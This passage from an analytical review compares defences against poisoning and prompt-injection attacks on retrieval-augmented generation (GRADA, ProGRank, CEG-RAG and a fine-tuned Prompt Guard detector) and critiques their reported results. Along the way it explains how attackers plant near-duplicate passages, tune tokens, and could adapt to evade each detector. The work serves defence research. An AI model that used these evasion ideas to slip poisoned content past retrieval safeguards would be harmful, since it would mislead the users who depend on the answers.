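However weak the group's links are, its average score is 1/*N*, the same as the average over all candidates. A single planted passage with no links gets only 0.15/*N*. If the attacker adds a near-copy and the penalty doesn't remove the link between the two, both passages rise to 1/*N*.

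Suppose two documents each have a similarity of 0.9 to the query and 0.95 to each other. The link between them has a weight of 0.95 − 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.23, so it remains. If five of ten candidates are selected, an average score could well be enough for a document to be included. It would not be enough if five were selected from 50, so a larger candidate pool should help GRADA.

Zheng and colleagues suggest grouping near-duplicates and merging them, which would counter this trick, but they did not test merging. The attacker could word the copies differently, but that would make them less similar, and they might lose their link.

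If fewer than five of the candidates are genuine, any method that always passes on five passages will include planted ones. With eight planted passages among ten candidates, at least three of the final five must be planted. To keep them all out, the system would have to send fewer passages to the generator or decline to answer.

### What ProGRank's probe measures

*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) uses the retriever's own behavior to look for planted passages, without a separate reranking model. It takes the bi-encoder's similarity score and subtracts a penalty if the score seems to depend on fragile features of the text.

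ProGRank tests a passage by scoring it repeatedly, 20 times in the main experiments, each time randomly hiding about a tenth of the passage's tokens and switching off some of the encoder's internal units. For each run, it computes a gradient *g*, which shows how the similarity score would respond to small changes in one small set of the encoder's parameters. ProGRank doesn't update those parameters. It uses the gradients only to check whether the score depends on the same things each time.

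One measure, called representational consistency, compares the length of the average gradient with the typical length of the individual ones:

$$\mathrm{Rep} = \frac{\big\|\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} g_r\big\|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r} \|g_r\|^2}}$$

*R* is the number of runs. The result is 1 if all the gradients are the same and close to 0 if they point in different directions and cancel out. The penalty is −log(Rep). ProGRank adds another penalty, called dispersion risk, that grows with the distance between the individual gradients and their average, up to a limit of 6. The final score is

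$$\tilde{s}(q,p) = s(q,p) - w(q,p)\,\big(P_{\mathrm{rep}} + P_{\mathrm{disp}}\big)$$

The weight *w* is larger for passages with a high similarity score, since only they can reach the top *k*.

A planted passage may score well because of a few tokens that the attacker tuned. The random changes hide those tokens in some runs but not in others, so the size of the gradient varies widely. A genuine passage usually matches the query through many words, so hiding a few of them should make less difference. Yin, Qi and Cheng present this as an intuition and don't claim that every planted passage is unstable.

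The penalties can easily outweigh similarity. Suppose, for simplicity, that each gradient is a single number. A steady passage gives 2, 2, 2 and 2 over four runs and gets no penalty. An unsteady one gives 4, 4, 0 and 0. Its Rep is 0.71, and its two penalties add up to about 6.2. With *w* = 0.5, it loses 3.1 points, while the similarity score can't be higher than 1. The unsteady passage would therefore rank below the steady one even if their similarity scores were 0.9 and 0.1, respectively.

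The weight does little to limit this. Yin, Qi and Cheng compute it by applying a sigmoid (an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1) to the difference between two similarity scores. If all the scores are between 0 and 1, the weight stays between 0.27 and 0.73. They nevertheless describe it as close to 1 for high-scoring passages and close to 0 for low-scoring ones.

### How well ProGRank works

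The test used 100 questions from each dataset and added the planted passages to 50 genuine ones for each question. On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, ProGRank ranked every planted passage outside the top 50, and so almost last, for about 70% of questions.

The next table shows how often a language-model judge found that the generator gave the attacker's answer, averaged over three attacks. The last column covers attacks designed to evade ProGRank.

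| Dataset | No defense | GRADA | ProGRank | ProGRank, evasive attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 91.2% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| Natural Questions | 75.6% | 5.5% | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| MS MARCO | 89.1% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

ProGRank's reported attack success rates of zero are probably less certain than they look. Several of its results have standard deviations that fit a sample of ten questions rather than the roughly 80 set aside for this test. For example, four correct answers out of ten would give exactly the reported accuracy of 0.400 and standard deviation of 0.516. If an attack fails on all ten questions, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. One average for a simpler success measure also doesn't match the rows above it.

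The choice of attacks also favored ProGRank. All three, including the version of PoisonedRAG tested, used gradients to tune some of the planted tokens. The simplest version of PoisonedRAG doesn't tune tokens, so the similarity of its passages may not depend on a few fragile tokens, and they might pass the probe. This is the most important gap in the evidence, because anyone can write such a passage without access to a model.

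The study's use of evasive attacks is a strength, since neither GRADA nor most other designs were tested against any. But the results cover only the final answers, so they don't show whether the evasive passages became stable and then lost their similarity to the query, or never became stable.

ProGRank also lowered answer quality on HotpotQA when there was no attack. The F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, fell from 0.44 to 0.30. GRADA did slightly worse, at 0.25. On the other two datasets, the differences were small and went in both directions. ProGRank took 4.7 seconds per question, compared with 0.9 for GRADA, because it computes gradients many times for each passage.

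### CEG-RAG: reading the reranker's activations

A BERT-type cross-encoder computes its relevance score from a vector of internal activations. That vector may also contain information that distinguishes planted passages from genuine ones but has little effect on the score.

Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues (2026), in *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals*, train a second classifier on these internal activations and call the system Cross-Encoder Guardian RAG (CEG-RAG). The operator keeps the existing reranker and gets a poison score from the same pass over the passage. Tan, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *RevPRAG*, instead look for poisoning in the generator's activations, after the generator has already processed the planted text.

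CEG-RAG learns through *multi-instance learning*, a method for cases where the labels apply to groups and not to single items. According to the project's code page, CyberScienceLab's *CEG-RAG*, the group is the set of retrieved passages, and each passage is represented by its vector from the reranker's last layer. The training data label only the whole set as poisoned or clean. In the standard form of the method, the label of a set follows from the unknown labels of its passages:

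$$Y = \max_i\, y_i$$

Here *y_i* is 1 if passage *i* is planted and 0 if it is genuine, so one planted passage makes the whole set poisoned.

The classifier has to learn which passages make a set poisoned. Suppose one set, labeled "poisoned", has four genuine passages about Sam Altman and a planted one about Tim Cook, and another set, labeled "clean", has similar Altman passages. The Altman passages can't explain the difference in labels, so training raises the Cook passage's suspicion score. After many such sets, the classifier can identify suspicious passages even though nobody labeled them individually.

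When CEG-RAG finds a poisoned set, it replaces the most suspicious passages with others, so the generator still receives the same number. Moradi and colleagues tested it on MS MARCO, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. It detected more than 85% of poisoned sets and located more than 88% of planted passages, with very few false alarms. Attack success fell by an average of 88.74%. If that is a relative reduction, an attack that had succeeded 90% of the time would succeed about 10% of the time. The results held with different reranker configurations.

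The paper's abstract gives these results for "a poisoning attack" and reports no test on attacks unseen in training. That test matters more for CEG-RAG than for GRADA or ProGRank, because CEG-RAG learns from examples of poisoning. A classifier trained on PoisonedRAG could learn only that planted passages repeat the question at the start. It might then miss an edited genuine passage, which has no such opening. The abstract gives no results for adaptive attackers or for the effect on clean questions.

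Nie and colleagues' attack already tunes passages to raise a cross-encoder's relevance score. An adaptive attacker with a copy of the CEG-RAG classifier could add its suspicion score to the search and try to lower it at the same time. Both scores come from the same vector, which may make it hard to change one without changing the other, but nobody has measured this.

### A detector trained on 104 queries

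*Can It Reach the Generator?* also tested detectors on its seven product-search attacks. A detector reads a document and decides whether it contains injected text. The researchers fine-tuned Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta with 86 million parameters, on attacked and clean documents from 104 queries, then tested it on documents from other queries.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of attacked documents that the detector flags with the share of flagged documents that were actually attacked. The balanced test had equal numbers of attacked and clean documents. The pipeline test used the ten reranked documents for each query, and about one in ten of these was attacked.

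| Attack | Original detector, balanced | Fine-tuned, balanced | Fine-tuned, pipeline | False share of alarms, pipeline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction override | 95.6% | 98.6% | 79.2% | 33.8% |
| CORE-review | 0.5% | 98.1% | 84.4% | 25.9% |
| CORE-reason | 0.0% | 98.6% | 85.2% | 25.2% |
| TAP | 0.0% | 95.4% | 78.9% | 29.2% |
| StealthRank | 5.8% | 98.4% | 82.6% | 28.7% |
| RAF | 1.0% | 90.4% | 76.2% | 31.7% |
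| STS | 80.6% | 98.6% | 82.1% | 29.7% |
| Average | 26.2% | 96.9% | 81.2% | 29.2% |

The original Prompt Guard caught plain commands but missed the two CORE attacks, which were the most successful in the full pipeline. Fine-tuning fixed this, but the training data included all seven types of attack, so the results only show that the detector recognizes familiar attacks on new products. The original detector's scores are a better guide to how it would handle an unfamiliar type, and it missed most of the types. A direct test would train the detector on six types and test it on the seventh.

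The researchers conclude that the attacks follow simple patterns that a detector can easily learn. The CORE texts, for instance, come from a template with a fixed layout. An attacker who knew about the detector could change the template, but the researchers didn't test this.

False alarms become a larger share of all alarms as attacks become rarer. If π is the share of documents with an attack, the false share of alarms is

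$$\frac{\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\pi)}{\mathrm{FPR}\,(1-\pi) + \mathrm{TPR}\,\pi}$$

The balanced results imply that the detector flags about 97% of attacked documents (TPR) and about 2.8% of clean ones (FPR). If one document in ten is attacked, about 20% of alarms should be false.

The actual figure was 29%. The researchers attribute the increase to the rarity of attacks and not to the detector flagging too much, but rarity explains only part of it. The pipeline results imply that the detector flagged more than 4% of the clean documents. The retriever also dropped some attacked documents, so for some attacks fewer than one document in ten was attacked, which would explain part of the gap.

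Most real collections probably have far fewer attacks. If one document in a thousand contained an attack, about 97% of the alarms a person reviewed would be false, even at the lower false positive rate of 2.8%.

### Should the detector come before the reranker?

A detector placed before a language-model reranker can remove injected text before the reranker reads it. Otherwise, the reranker can amplify an attack by moving the planted passage up the ranking. A detector placed after the reranker could still remove the planted passage, but that passage might already have pushed a good one out of the top *k*. In a listwise prompt, it might also have changed the order of the others.

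The detector scores in the table come from documents the reranker had already reordered. Order doesn't affect how the detector scores a single document, so it should do about as well on the same ten documents before reranking. Nobody has measured how much this would lower the attacks' success rates.

A detector that runs before the reranker has to check every candidate passage. With 100 clean candidates and a false positive rate of 2.8%, it would wrongly remove about three passages per query. This often does little harm, because the reranker can choose from the other 97. It matters more when only one or two passages answer the question. If only one does, the system would lose it in about 3% of cases. An operator could reduce this risk by ranking suspicious passages lower instead of removing them, but a language-model reranker would then still read the injected text.

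The detector need not slow down queries. It judges a document by its text alone, so the operator could run it once when the document enters the collection and store the result, as with a bi-encoder's vectors. GRADA, ProGRank and CEG-RAG can't be run in advance because their scores depend on the query.

The detector doesn't use the query, which also limits what it can find. A passage that falsely states that Tim Cook runs OpenAI contains no instruction, so an injection detector is unlikely to flag it. Such false claims are the main concern with a cross-encoder, which doesn't follow instructions, and a method that compares passages with one another is more likely to help. An operator with a language-model reranker may need to run the detector first and then a method like GRADA, but no published test combines the two.
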